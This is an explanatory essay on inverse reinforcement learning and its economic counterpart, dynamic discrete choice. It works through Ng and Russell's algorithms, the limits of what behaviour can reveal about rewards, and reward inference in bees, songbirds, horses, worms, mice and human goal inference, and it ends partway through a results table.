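Economists call the field that grew out of Rust's approach *dynamic discrete choice* (DDC). It is a branch of structural estimation, the practice of fitting the parameters of a decision-maker's objective to observed choices. They usually use it to predict the effects of untried policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data offer little guide to the effects of a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences and calculated that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on gasoline could make most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) more often want to build a machine that can do what the demonstrator does, such as drive.

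Economics and IRL now use nearly the same equations. IRL's maximum causal entropy method, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010, gives the same choice probabilities and smoothed Bellman equation as Rust's model. Researchers sometimes derived these equations independently. In 2024, Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues derived the IRL formula from extreme value shocks, in effect rediscovering the economists' version.

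The two fields explain the randomness in these equations differently. In DDC, the agent always takes the best action, and its choices look random only because the economist lacks some of the agent's information. In maximum entropy IRL, the agent's objective includes a bonus for randomizing. If two actions have the same value before the random terms or the bonus are counted, the value of the state in both models is ln 2, or about 0.69 units, above the value of either action. For an economist, those 0.69 units are a real benefit, since Zurcher gains by using information only he has to choose the better option each month. In the entropy model, they are the bonus for randomizing. The models make identical predictions, but an estimate of how much a new policy would help people should include the benefit from private information, while there is no obvious reason to include the bonus.

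Most DDC studies also specify and estimate the dynamics. Some IRL methods are *model-free*, which means they use recorded transitions from one state to the next without estimating the probabilities behind them. This saves a lot of computation in large problems. But these methods still implicitly assume that the agent's beliefs match the recorded transitions, the same rational expectations that Sargent needed. Predicting behavior under new dynamics also still requires a model of those dynamics.

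In both fields, many reward functions can fit the same behavior. Hotz and Miller in 1993 and Rust in 1994 showed this for dynamic discrete choice models, before Ng, Harada and Russell described potential-based rewards in 1999. Economists usually respond by fixing the reward of one action in every state. If the fixed value is wrong, the model can still fit the data perfectly but mispredict behavior under new conditions.

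Several recent studies combine methods from economics and machine learning. According to Rawat and Rust, Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) used temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning technique, to estimate DDC models without modeling the dynamics. Their estimator is less precise than Rust's when the economist knows the right form for the dynamics, but can be more precise when the dynamics need a richer model. Kang and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to recover rewards and proved that their method converges if the reward for one action in each state is known and the networks are flexible enough to represent the true values.

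Lee and colleagues (2026) applied an IRL method to people reading serialized fiction, including the chapter text in the state. To identify the reward, they used the economists' solution of assuming that a reader who quits gets zero reward from then on. They then used the result to compare ways of charging for episodes, an economic question. The software package econirl (2026) runs several estimators on the same simulated version of Zurcher's problem, with 500 buses over 80 periods.

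### What was new in 1998

Rust had already used the central idea of the 1998 proposal. He observed a person making decisions over time in an uncertain environment, modeled the problem as an MDP and inferred the person's objective. In a footnote, he described his study as solving the "inverse" of the usual operations research problem, in which the analyst starts from an objective and derives the best replacement policy.

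Rawat and Rust describe the origins of DDC and IRL as independent. That may be true of the methods, but Russell's reference list includes Sargent's study and Rust's paper on Bellman's principle, so he knew at least some of the economists' work. The list does not include Kalman's paper or the bus study.

Russell's question was much broader than the earlier ones. Kalman's answer covered linear controllers with quadratic costs, and Rust had chosen in advance which costs Zurcher might care about. The 1998 definition covers any agent and any form of reward. Its inputs also include measurements of what the agent senses, whereas Rust had to represent Zurcher's private information as random noise. Because Russell posed the question within reinforcement learning, a machine could in principle take the inferred reward and learn to maximize it.

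Kalman and Rust could get definite answers partly because they allowed so few kinds of objective. With no restriction on the reward, many rewards fit the same behavior, so computing one required a rule for choosing among them.

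## The first method for computing a reward from behavior

Andrew Ng and Russell published three algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Russell had not proposed one in 1998, as Adams, Cody and Beling (2022) note. The simplest of the three assumes a finite number of states and an observer who knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's entire policy. Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions make that policy optimal, then added rules for choosing one of them.

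### The condition on the reward

In this method, the reward depends only on the state, so a reward function is a list R with one number per state. The observer can relabel the actions so that the demonstrator takes action a1 in every state. P_a1 is the table of transition probabilities for a1, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. P_a is the same table for some other action a.

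The demonstrator's value in each state is the reward there plus the discounted expected value of the next state:

V = R + γ P_a1 V, and therefore V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R

Here I is the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. The inverse always exists because γ is less than 1. The policy is optimal exactly when, given these values, a1 is at least as good as every other action in every state:

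R(s) + γ Σ P_a1(s, s′) V(s′) ≥ R(s) + γ Σ P_a(s, s′) V(s′)

R(s) appears on both sides, so it drops out, as Songhwai Oh shows in the course slides *Robot Learning*. Dividing by γ leaves P_a1 V ≥ P_a V, which compares only the expected values of the states that the two actions lead to. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Every entry of the result must be nonnegative for every action a other than a1. The observer knows everything in this expression except R, so each entry gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A problem with 25 states and four actions has 75 of these inequalities.

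### A case with two states

Suppose there are two states and γ is 0.9. From either state, a1 leads to state 1 and a2 leads to state 2. The demonstrator always takes a1.

Starting in state 1, the demonstrator stays there forever and collects R1 at every step, which is worth R1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10R1. Starting in state 2, it collects R2 once and then moves to state 1, so the value is R2 + 0.9 × 10R1, or R2 + 9R1. Taking a1 is optimal if state 1 is worth at least as much as state 2:

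10R1 ≥ R2 + 9R1, which reduces to R1 ≥ R2

The rewards (1, 0), (100, −3) and (−5, −6) all pass. So does (0, 0), because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. The observer could require a1 to be strictly better than a2, which would rule out (0, 0) but not (0.001, 0). Skanda Vaidyanath also notes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the paper, that some rewards arbitrarily close to zero would still be solutions in the general case.

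The condition also assumes that the demonstrator never makes mistakes. Suppose the demonstrator prefers state 1 but wrongly takes a2 whenever it is in state 2. It stays wherever it starts, so the two values are 10R1 and 10R2. Its action in state 1 is optimal only if R1 is at least R2, and its action in state 2 is optimal only if R2 is at least R1. Both conditions hold only when R1 and R2 are equal, so the inferred rewards show no preference for state 1. Ng and Russell recognized suboptimal behavior as an important problem for later research, according to The Gradient.

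### Choosing one reward

Ng and Russell preferred reward functions that make the demonstrator's choices clearly better than the alternatives. For each state, they took the difference in value between the demonstrator's action and the next-best action, then added up the differences. A reward function scores zero if, in every state, another action is just as good as the demonstrator's.

They also preferred small rewards, on the grounds that these are simpler, and subtracted a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute values. The observer chooses the weight of the penalty, λ, and a limit R_max on the size of any single reward. The problem is then to maximize

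Σ min (P_a1(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R − λ Σ |R(s)|

while satisfying the optimality condition and keeping every reward between −R_max and R_max. P_a1(s) is the row of the table for state s, the minimum is over the actions other than a1, and both sums run over all states. With a few extra variables to represent the minimum and the absolute values, this becomes a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves efficiently.

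In the two-state case, the gap is R1 − R2 in each state. (The difference in discounted value is 0.9 times that, but the program leaves out this constant.) The observer therefore maximizes

2(R1 − R2) − λ(|R1| + |R2|)

with both rewards between −1 and 1. Raising R1 from zero to 1 adds 2 to the total gap and costs λ, and so does lowering R2 from zero to −1. If λ is below 2, both changes are worthwhile and the answer is (1, −1). If λ is above 2, neither is, and the answer is (0, 0). At exactly 2 there is a tie.

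No penalty weight makes (1, 0) the program's unique solution, even though a designer who wanted the agent in state 1 might well have written that reward. The program gives state 2 a negative reward because this widens the gap, but the demonstrator's behavior provides no evidence for or against it.

The penalty is more useful when there are more states. Put three squares in a row, let a1 move right and a2 move left, and suppose that an agent moving into a wall stays where it is. If the demonstrator always goes right and γ is again 0.9, the total gap works out at 3.8 times the reward of the right square, minus 1.8 times that of the middle square, minus 2 times that of the left square. A square gets a nonzero reward only if its multiplier is larger than λ:

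| Penalty weight λ | Left square | Middle square | Right square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1.8 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 2 and 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When λ is just below the value at which every reward becomes zero, the program rewards only the square where the demonstrator ends up. Ng and Russell found that such a threshold exists in general, and Vaidyanath concludes that the best λ is just below it. The size of the rewards is still arbitrary. Doubling a reward function doubles both the gaps and the penalty, so the program scales up any nonzero solution until some state's reward reaches the limit R_max, which the observer chose.

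A simple reward function that explains the behavior is not necessarily the demonstrator's true one. If the demonstrator's true rewards were 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right, always going right would still be optimal. The program would return the same table, since its only inputs are the policy, the dynamics and the observer's settings.

### Features and recorded trajectories

A table of rewards is impossible when there are infinitely many states, as there are for a car whose position and speed vary continuously. Ng and Russell's next algorithm builds the reward from features, which are measured properties of a state:

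R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_d φ_d(s)

The observer chooses the features φ in advance, and the program finds their weights α, each between −1 and 1. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of a policy is also a weighted sum with the same weights, so the problem remains linear. The observer can't check infinitely many states, so the program uses a large sample of them.

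No useful combination of the chosen features may make the demonstrator's policy optimal in every state. Ng and Russell therefore allowed violations (negative gaps) but counted them double. Gaps of 3 in one state and −1 in another score 3 − 2 = 1, while gaps of 1 and −1 score 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than the score of 0 for an all-zero reward.

Both of these algorithms require the demonstrator's complete policy. A person watching an animal or a driver has only a finite set of recorded trajectories, and the remaining algorithm deals with that case. It compares the demonstrator with a growing collection of other policies, all starting from the same state:

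1. Start with one random policy. Estimate the discounted total of each feature for that policy by simulation, and for the demonstrator from the recordings.
2. Find the weights that maximize the demonstrator's total advantage over the policies in the collection, again counting negative gaps double.
3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the resulting reward, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

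Suppose the features are a driver's progress and the distance kept from the car in front. The recorded driver's discounted totals are 6 for progress and 2 for distance, and a random policy's are 3 and 3. The driver has more progress but less distance than the random policy, so the program sets the weights to 1 and −1, as if the driver disliked keeping a distance. The best policy for that reward tailgates. Its totals are 7 and 0, so it earns a reward of 7, while the recorded driver earns 4. With the tailgater in the collection, those weights score 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, because the driver leads the random policy by 4 but trails the tailgater by 3, and shortfalls count double. The best weights are now 1 and 1, which give the driver 8, the tailgater 7 and the random policy 6.

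The observer repeats the loop until satisfied with the result. This version needs no table of transition probabilities, but it needs a simulator and a way to find the best policy for any reward. It takes a lot of computation because each pass includes an entire reinforcement learning problem. In the course slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) calls it not very practical or efficient but an important first step. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method also alternates between choosing weights and finding policies.

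### The experiments

Ng and Russell tried their algorithms on three small simulated problems. Shaz-5, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a software repository that reimplements them, describes these designs:

| Problem | Movement | True reward | Form of the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | Four compass directions, with a 30% chance of a random direction instead | Only the upper-right square, where the task ends | One number per square |
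| Mountain car | A car has to reach the top of a hill; its state is its position and velocity | −1 per step until it arrives, with no discounting | Weighted sum of 26 bell-shaped functions of position |
| Continuous grid | Steps of 0.2, plus noise, in a square with sides of length 1 | 1 in a corner region measuring 0.2 by 0.2, and 0 elsewhere | Weighted sum of two-dimensional bell-shaped functions |

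On the 5 × 5 grid, increasing the penalty weight gave a simpler reward function, as The Gradient shows with plots from the paper. Shaz-5's own version closely approximated the true reward on the same grid. It captured the structure of the true reward for the mountain car and produced reasonable solutions on the continuous grid, where it used sampled trajectories. Shaz-5 describes these results without giving error figures.

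These problems suited the method. In both grids the true reward was concentrated in one place, and a penalty on large rewards favors that kind of answer. For the mountain car, the observer allowed the reward to depend only on position, which is all that determines whether the car has reached the top. The experiments therefore show that the algorithms can find a simple reward when the true reward is simple. A demonstrator with different rewards on a dozen squares would have been a harder test.

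According to a summary by Mittal (2023), Ng and Russell ended with questions about shaping rewards, noise, identifiability, behavior that is consistent with a reward only in some regions, and partially observable environments. Russell's 1998 definition had already included partially observable environments. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, Choi and Kim (2011) extended the 2000 algorithms to agents that cannot see the full state.

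### What behavior alone can fix

More data cannot remove the ambiguity if all of it comes from the same policy in the same environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this limit by treating the observed behavior as a function of the reward. Reward functions that produce the same behavior form a group, and even with infinite data, an observer can at best find the right group. In the two-state example, if the data reveal every optimal action, the three groups are R1 > R2, R1 < R2, and R1 = R2.

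Anything more specific comes from the rule for breaking ties. Adams and colleagues describe a 2011 method by Qiao and Beling that keeps Ng and Russell's condition but replaces their preferences with a prior, which describes the rewards the observer thought likely beforehand. The method picks the most probable reward that satisfies the condition. In the two-state case, an observer who expected (1, 0) gets (1, 0), and one who expected (0, 0) gets (0, 0), which is useless. Both rewards fit the behavior perfectly, so the demonstrations can't correct either expectation.

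An observer can learn more from an agent that chooses probabilistically. Suppose the demonstrator takes a1 nine times in ten, and its choices follow the same formula as Harold Zurcher's in Rust's model. The discounted value of a1 must then exceed that of a2 by ln 9, or about 2.2 units. Since this difference is 0.9 × (R1 − R2), R1 is about 2.44 units higher than R2. The observer knows the size of the preference as well as its direction, though only relative to the randomness in the choices. The rewards (2.44, 0) and (3.44, 1) still fit the choices equally well because R1 − R2 is the same in both.

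The ambiguity is larger if the reward can depend on the action as well as the state. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that an observer can then choose any value function and find a matching reward that explains the behavior. For example, a 5 × 5 grid with four actions per square has 100 rewards to infer. The choice probabilities fix 75 quantities, and the other 25, one value for each square, are free. Potential-based shaping gives a designer the same freedom.

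Under the same kind of probabilistic choice, an observer can still work out how much better one policy is than another in the observed environment without knowing the true reward. *Efficient Inference For Inverse Reinforcement Learning And Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that the logarithm of the choice probabilities can replace the reward when comparing the values of two policies. Changing the free values adds the same amount to the value of every policy that starts from the same state, so the difference between policies stays the same. Recovering the reward itself requires a normalization like the one economists use.

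The algorithms of 2000 each used behavior from a single environment, whereas Russell's 1998 definition had called for varied circumstances. Suppose the observer of the two-state demonstrator can give it a known bonus for being in state 2. If it switches from a1 to a2 when the bonus passes 0.7, then R1 − R2 is 0.7. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies a general version in which an unknown reward is added to each task's known reward. It proves that two unknown rewards lead to the same optimal policies in all possible tasks only if they differ by a constant.

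The observer can rarely try every task, so the choice of environments matters. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple greedy algorithm for choosing a limited number of environments that together reveal nearly as much about the reward as any set of that size could. A badly chosen second environment may add little. In the 2021 paper's example with quadratic rewards, each of two agents' policies narrows the candidate rewards to a line. If the lines cross, the shared reward is known up to a constant, but if they are parallel, either no reward or infinitely many rewards fit both agents.

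*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats the leftover constant as a matter of representation with no real consequence. That is correct if every state receives the constant, including the state the agent is in after finishing, but a constant that applies only while the task lasts can change which policy is best. For example, adding 2 to the mountain car's reward of −1 per step would give it 1 point for every step before it reaches the top, so its best policy would be to never reach the top.

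## Finding out what animals are optimizing

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell wrote the rewards for the simulated problems themselves, so they could check the inferred rewards against the true ones. This check is impossible for a bee or a horse, because nobody knows the animal's true reward function. The paper's abstract still lists "ascertaining the reward function being optimized by a natural system" as a use for the method, and Arora and Doshi trace this motive to Russell's 1998 proposal.

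Biologists who model animal learning as reinforcement learning must specify a reward. They are then guessing both what the animal is after and how it learns, and they can test only the two guesses together against the data, as with Rust's bus records. The reward is therefore an empirical unknown, like the animal's eyesight or top speed, and a modeler can't simply stipulate it.

Russell's 1998 reference list includes studies of bees, songbirds and horses. The bee and songbird researchers chose a reward and built a model that learned from it. The horse researchers compared two possible objectives.

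### Bees and nectar

*Foraging in an Uncertain Environment Using Predictive Hebbian Learning*, by Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, models bumblebees choosing between artificial flowers. It is an earlier conference version of the 1995 article that Russell cited. In the original experiments, by Leslie Real and colleagues, every blue flower held 2 microliters of nectar. A third of the yellow flowers held 6 microliters and the rest were empty, so both colors averaged 2 microliters. The bees made 85 percent of their visits to blue flowers. When the experimenters swapped the colors, the bees switched to yellow within one to three visits.

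The model bee keeps a predicted reward for each color. After each flower, it moves that color's prediction a fixed fraction of the way toward the reward it received. It then picks a color using the same kind of probability formula as Rust's bus engine model. Montague and colleagues assumed that the reward levels off as the volume of nectar grows, so a 6-microliter flower is worth less than three 2-microliter ones. When the fraction was 0.9, which gives the bee a very short memory, the model bees made 83 percent of their visits to blue. After the swap, this fell to 20 percent, compared with 23 percent for the real bees.

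This close fit is weak evidence that a bee's reward levels off, because a bee whose reward is proportional to volume could also make about 83 percent of its visits to blue flowers in the long run. Suppose this bee's reward is 1 for a blue flower and 3 or 0 for a yellow one, and it remembers only the last flower of each color. After an empty yellow flower, it rates yellow at 0 and blue at 1. If the formula multiplies these ratings by 2 before comparing them, the bee picks yellow only 12 percent of the time, so the low rating tends to last. After a full yellow flower, it picks yellow 98 percent of the time, but two-thirds of yellow flowers are empty, so the rating soon drops back to 0.

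So the bees' caution could come from the reward or from the way they learn. In *Quantitative tests of an associative theory of risk-sensitivity in honeybees*, Shapiro, Couvillon and Bitterman (2001) used a simple theory of associative learning to predict the results of four experiments with considerable accuracy.

Real's bees also gave up nectar to avoid uncertainty. They lost nothing by avoiding yellow when both colors had the same average nectar, but the experimenters had to raise the average of the variable flowers before the bees visited both colors equally. Montague and colleagues' model reproduced this trade-off too, again with a short memory.

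### Birdsong

A young male songbird memorizes the song of an adult, usually his father, and later practices until his own song resembles it. In *A Novel Reinforcement Model of Birdsong Vocalization Learning*, Doya and Sejnowski assumed that the reward is the similarity between the bird's sound and the memorized one. They stored a sound picture of each of the five syllables in a phrase of zebra finch song. Their program scored each attempt by the cosine between its sound picture and the stored one, which equals 1 for a perfect match.

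The program controlled a simulated vocal organ through a network of connections. It changed the connections at random, kept changes that scored better than the recent average, and used earlier results to choose a promising direction for the next change. After 200 to 300 attempts, the score reached 0.9. A second program that learned from the first one's song reached 0.96, so some of the first program's error probably came from differences between the simulated vocal organ and a real one.

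Independent evidence indicates that similarity matters to the bird. A bird deafened while practicing develops a highly abnormal song, whereas deafening an adult with a finished song has little immediate effect. These results don't show how the bird judges similarity. Doya and Sejnowski gave every syllable its own score, which made learning easier, but real birds need tens of thousands of attempts. In *Learning the sound inventory of a complex vocal skill*, Toutounji, Zai and colleagues (2024) found that the standard model, which rewards the bird for sounding like its tutor, fails to explain learning in juveniles. They proposed an intrinsic reward, one that the bird generates itself.

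### Why horses change gait

As a horse speeds up, it changes from a walk to a trot and then to a gallop. In 1981, Hoyt and Taylor explained these changes by energy use. Their ponies used more energy as they sped up, but the curve relating energy to speed differed for each gait, and the ponies changed gait at about the speeds where the curves crossed. Ponies that kept to one gait beyond its normal range used more energy than they would have after changing gait. Taylor later recounted that he and Hoyt also found that, within each gait, horses moving over the ground choose the speeds that use the least energy per unit of distance.

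A pony might change from a trot to a gallop to save energy, but the change also reduces the peak forces on its legs, so that is another plausible objective. Suppose that, for an unloaded pony, galloping takes less energy and produces lower peak forces than trotting above 5 meters per second, and the reverse is true below that speed. The pony will then change gait at 5 meters per second whether it minimizes energy, force or any mixture of the two. More observations of the unloaded pony would not help an observer choose between these objectives.

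Adding a load can help show whether a pony minimizes energy or force. Suppose that with the load, galloping involves less force than trotting above 4.5 meters per second but still uses less energy only above 5. A pony that minimizes force will then change gait at 4.5, and one that minimizes energy will change at 5. If galloping's advantages in force and energy grow at the same rate with speed, a pony that gives energy a weight of w and force a weight of 1 − w will change at 4.5 + 0.5w. A change at 4.6 would therefore mean that energy has a weight of 0.2.

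Farley and Taylor ran this kind of experiment in 1991. Ponies carrying extra weight started to gallop at a lower speed but at the same critical level of force. Measurements of oxygen consumption indicated that the ponies switched to a gallop at speeds where galloping used more energy than trotting. Farley and Taylor concluded that force triggers the switch.

*The energetics of the trot–gallop transition* tested the same two explanations with a different intervention, a 10 percent uphill slope. Trotting uphill takes much more energy, but the researchers expected the peak forces to be about the same as on level ground. If force triggers the switch to a gallop, the horses should switch at the same speed as on level ground. If energy triggers it, they should switch at the speed where the uphill energy curves for trotting and galloping cross.

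The researchers put seven horses on a treadmill, changed its speed in small steps and held each speed for a minute. To find the speed at which trotting and galloping used equal energy, they trained the horses to trot or gallop on command at the same speed and measured their oxygen consumption. They found this speed for five horses on the level and four on the slope.

| Average speed, meters per second | Level | 10% slope |
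|---|---|---|
| Trotting and galloping use equal energy | 5.11 | 4.43 |
| Fastest speed at which the horses kept trotting | 5.09 | 4.44 |
| Slowest speed at which they kept galloping | 5.71 | 4.98 |

The fastest sustained trot was almost exactly at the crossing point in both conditions, and the changeover speeds fell by about 13 percent on the slope. This favors the explanation that horses change gait to save energy. It also contradicts Farley and Taylor's measurements, since at their slowest sustained gallop these horses used less energy than they would have trotting. The researchers called the discrepancy puzzling. Farley and Taylor's ponies were much smaller, at about 140 kilograms compared with 467 for the horses, and the treadmill speeds changed in a different way, but the researchers doubted that such differences could explain the discrepancy.

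The force explanation could still be right if the slope shifts force from the front legs to the hind legs. Forces on the front legs might then trigger the change of gait on level ground, and forces on the hind legs might do so uphill. The researchers had used the timing of the horses' strides and tendon measurements in turkeys to infer that the peak forces were the same.

Neither explanation accounts for why the horses repeatedly switched gaits at speeds between the two changeover points. Galloping required less energy and less force throughout this range, so a horse minimizing either one would have no reason to return to a trot. *Interstride variability triggers gait transitions in mammals and birds* (Granatosky, 2018) considers another possible trigger, how much one stride differs from the next.

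Granatosky also notes that it is unclear what bodily signal an animal might use to detect that changing gait could save energy. But an animal can save energy without sensing how much it is using. If high limb forces usually occur at speeds where galloping uses less energy, a horse that responds to force will usually pick the gait that saves energy. A heavy load would produce high forces at lower speeds, so the horse would start galloping before doing so saved energy. Farley and Taylor's result therefore fits both a horse that aims to limit force and one that uses force as a cue for saving energy.

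### More attributes, more possible weights

The researchers who studied horses could measure both of their candidate objectives. A foraging bee, however, may be trading off nectar, flight time and risk, and nobody knows in advance how much weight it gives each one.

Suppose a bee can fly 5 seconds to a flower with 2 microliters of nectar or 15 seconds to one with 3 microliters, where a spider is waiting. It chooses the nearer flower. Let t be the cost of a second's flight and k the cost of the risk, both in microliters of nectar. The bee's choice shows only that

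10t + k ≥ 1

A bee that ignores spiders and counts each second of flight as a loss of 0.1 microliters of nectar would make this choice. So would a bee that doesn't mind flying but counts the spider as a loss of 1 microliter, or one that counts both at half those amounts. The choice would seem to confirm a model that used any of these pairs of values, though the pairs predict different choices when the spider leaves. Analysts who use multiattribute utility theory can ask a person about such trade-offs, but experimenters studying a bee have to vary one attribute at a time, as Real did by giving both colors of flower the same average amount of nectar.

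The weights may also change with hunger, as the value of the food at the fork does. *Quantitative approaches to energy and glucose homeostasis* contrasts feeding with electrical stimulation of a rat's brain, which researchers can treat as a constant reward.

A modeler may also have left out an attribute. According to Keasar (2002), bumblebees do not maximize expected reward as an ideal gambler would, by finding the best option and staying with it. They typically make most of their visits to one rewarding species of flower. Their visits to other species could be mistakes, but they could also be useful if the best species changes from week to week, because a bee has to visit the others to find out.

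### Rewards inferred from worms and mice

Researchers have since inferred rewards from recordings of animals. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) studied the roundworm *C. elegans*. They raised worms at 20°C with or without food, placed 80 to 150 of them at a time on a plate with a temperature gradient, and tracked them for an hour. A worm can't sense its position on the plate, so they defined its state as the temperature and how fast the temperature was changing.

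Their model assumes that a worm tends to keep moving as it already is, but favors states with a higher value:

π(s′ | s) ∝ p(s′ | s) exp v(s′)

Here p is the probability of reaching state s′ if the worm does nothing to change course, v is the value of that state, and π is the probability of what the worm actually does. If two next states are equally likely under p but one has a value 1 unit higher, the worm enters that one 73 percent of the time. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the values that made the recorded movements most likely, with a penalty for large differences between similar states. The reward then follows from the values:

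r(s) = v(s) − ln Σ p(s′ | s) exp v(s′)

Adding the same constant to every value changes neither the predicted movements nor the reward. The model therefore avoids much of the usual ambiguity, but only because the researchers specified p, which describes how a worm drifts when it isn't steering. If they got p wrong, the error will carry over into the inferred reward.

Fed worms placed the highest value on a steady 20°C. They favored warming in colder places and cooling in warmer ones. Starved worms avoided 20°C and responded only to the temperature itself. When the researchers destroyed the AFD neurons, which detect changes in temperature, the preference for warming or cooling disappeared from the inferred values, which is good evidence that the method had captured something real about the worms.

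To test the model's predictions, Yamaguchi and colleagues divided the data into nine parts and predicted each part from the other eight. The model with both temperature and its rate of change predicted the data significantly better than one with temperature alone (p = 0.0002). They also ran the method on 1,000 shuffled versions of the temperature records, and the patterns in the fed worms' values were stronger than chance would explain (p < 0.001). However, neither test compares the model with a rule that predicts a worm's next movement directly from the same two measurements, without rewards. The tests therefore show which information the worms use, but not whether a reward explains their behavior better than such a rule.

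A mouse in a maze may alternate between seeking water and returning home, turning one way at a junction when it is going to drink and the other way afterward. A reward that depends only on location can't explain this, because the best turn at that junction would always be the same. Ashwood and colleagues therefore allowed the reward to vary over time. According to *Integrating inverse reinforcement learning into data-driven mechanistic computational models*, they found different rewards for mice with restricted and unrestricted access to water. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) presents a method in which the reward can switch and the animal's decisions can depend on its history.

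*Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied inverse reinforcement learning to mice in two settings. Mice hunting crickets switched between a few objectives during each hunt. As mice learned a labyrinth with cues, their inferred rewards changed gradually. The models predicted actions that the researchers had not used to fit them, and simulated mice reproduced key features of the real animals' performance.

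Testing these models on actions withheld from fitting is especially important, because a reward that may change at every step can fit any recording. A harder test would compare them with a model that also switches between modes but gives each mode its own habits instead of a reward. If both predicted equally well, the rewards would offer an interpretation of the behavior without improving the predictions.

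Freely moving animals are harder to study than animals in a maze. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes a method that can model both. However, the method can recover rewards only when the states and actions are discrete, because the values it needs are otherwise too hard to compute.

Brain measurements provide a way to check inferred rewards without predicting behavior. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the behavior of mice exploring an arena with no explicit reward, and compared them with recorded levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning. Methods that treated the reward in each situation as a single fixed number produced a moderate correlation. The paper's own method, which infers a range of possible rewards, produced a stronger correlation, especially when it allowed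 the range to be lopsided. Even a perfect method might not produce a correlation near 1, since many neuroscientists think dopamine signals the difference between expected and received reward rather than the reward itself.

### Do animals optimize anything?

Animals may not be optimizing a reward at all. A bee that keeps flying at a window pane, for example, does not seem to be optimizing anything. It may simply follow evolved rules that usually work, even when they fail.

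One reply is that a reward can summarize behavior without being represented in the animal's brain. A ball rolling into a bowl settles where its potential energy is lowest, though it doesn't calculate energy. Likewise, a biologist can describe a worm as maximizing a reward without claiming that its neurons store one.

That reply is not enough on its own, because for any behavior there is some reward that fits it. A summary is useful if it is shorter than the behavior it describes or if it predicts what the animal will do in new conditions. The worm model is reasonably short. If the researchers divide temperature and its rate of change into 20 steps each, there are 400 states and 400 values to estimate, whereas a full table of the probabilities of moving between states would have 160,000 entries. But Yamaguchi and colleagues also describe the fed worms' strategy as proportional-derivative control,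 a standard engineering rule that responds to the distance from a target and how fast that distance is changing. That rule needs only a few numbers, so the reward is not the shorter summary.

New conditions provide a better test. Suppose an experimenter puts the worms on a surface that makes turning much harder. A worm that maximizes its reward should change its strategy to suit the surface, while one with a fixed rule should respond to temperature as before, even if this now wastes effort. Opening a door behind the bee at the window is a similar test. If the bee's reward is getting outside, it should eventually turn around. If it keeps flying at the glass, an observer can still say that its reward is light, but this predicts no more than a rule of flying toward light would.

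The hypothesis that horses minimize energy use passed a test of this kind when it correctly predicted that the seven horses would start to gallop at a lower speed on the slope. The prediction could succeed without the horses representing energy. Farley and Taylor's ponies did not fit the hypothesis, because they switched to a gallop when galloping still used more energy than trotting.

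## Inferring what people want, and the later use in AI safety

Someone who sees a neighbor stop on the way to the bus, pat her pockets and hurry home will guess that she has forgotten something. Psychologists have asked whether people make such guesses through a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

### Goal inference as inverse planning

In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed that an observer works out how a roughly rational agent would pursue each possible goal, then judges which goal best explains what the agent did. They tested this with animated dots moving through simple mazes. In their model, the dot loses 1 point for each straight step and √2 points for each diagonal step until it reaches its goal.

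The model assumes that dots usually take the best action but sometimes don't. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, an earlier version of the work, write this as

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp( β Q(s, a, g) )

Q(s, a, g) is the value of taking action a in state s when the goal is g, which here is minus the expected cost of getting there. The number β sets how reliable the dot is. At β = 0 it moves at random, and at a very high β it almost always takes the best action. Harold Zurcher's choices in Rust's model follow the same kind of formula. The observer then applies Bayes' rule:

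P(g | actions) ∝ P(actions | g) P(g)

P(g) is how likely the observer thought each goal was beforehand.

Suppose a wall with a gap in it stands between a dot and two equally likely goals, A and B. Going around the wall scores the same as going through the gap if the goal is A, but 2 points worse if it is B. With β = 1, a dot heading for A goes around half the time and a dot heading for B only 12 percent of the time, so seeing the dot go around raises the probability of A from 50 to 81 percent. With β = 0.5, the probability rises to only 65 percent, because a less reliable dot is more likely to have taken the worse route by mistake. If the wall had no gap, going around it would be no evidence of the dot's goal, since every dot would have to do so.

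People reason in much the same way. In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 animations that paused before the dot arrived, and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked goals. When the dot had gone around a wall instead of through a gap in it, they rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even though the dot's latest moves were consistent with both goals.

In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw examples of a dot's paths and predicted its route from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues compared the answers with three versions of their model and with a simple rule. The table gives the correlations, calculated in a way that guards against overfitting:

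| Assumption about the dot | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
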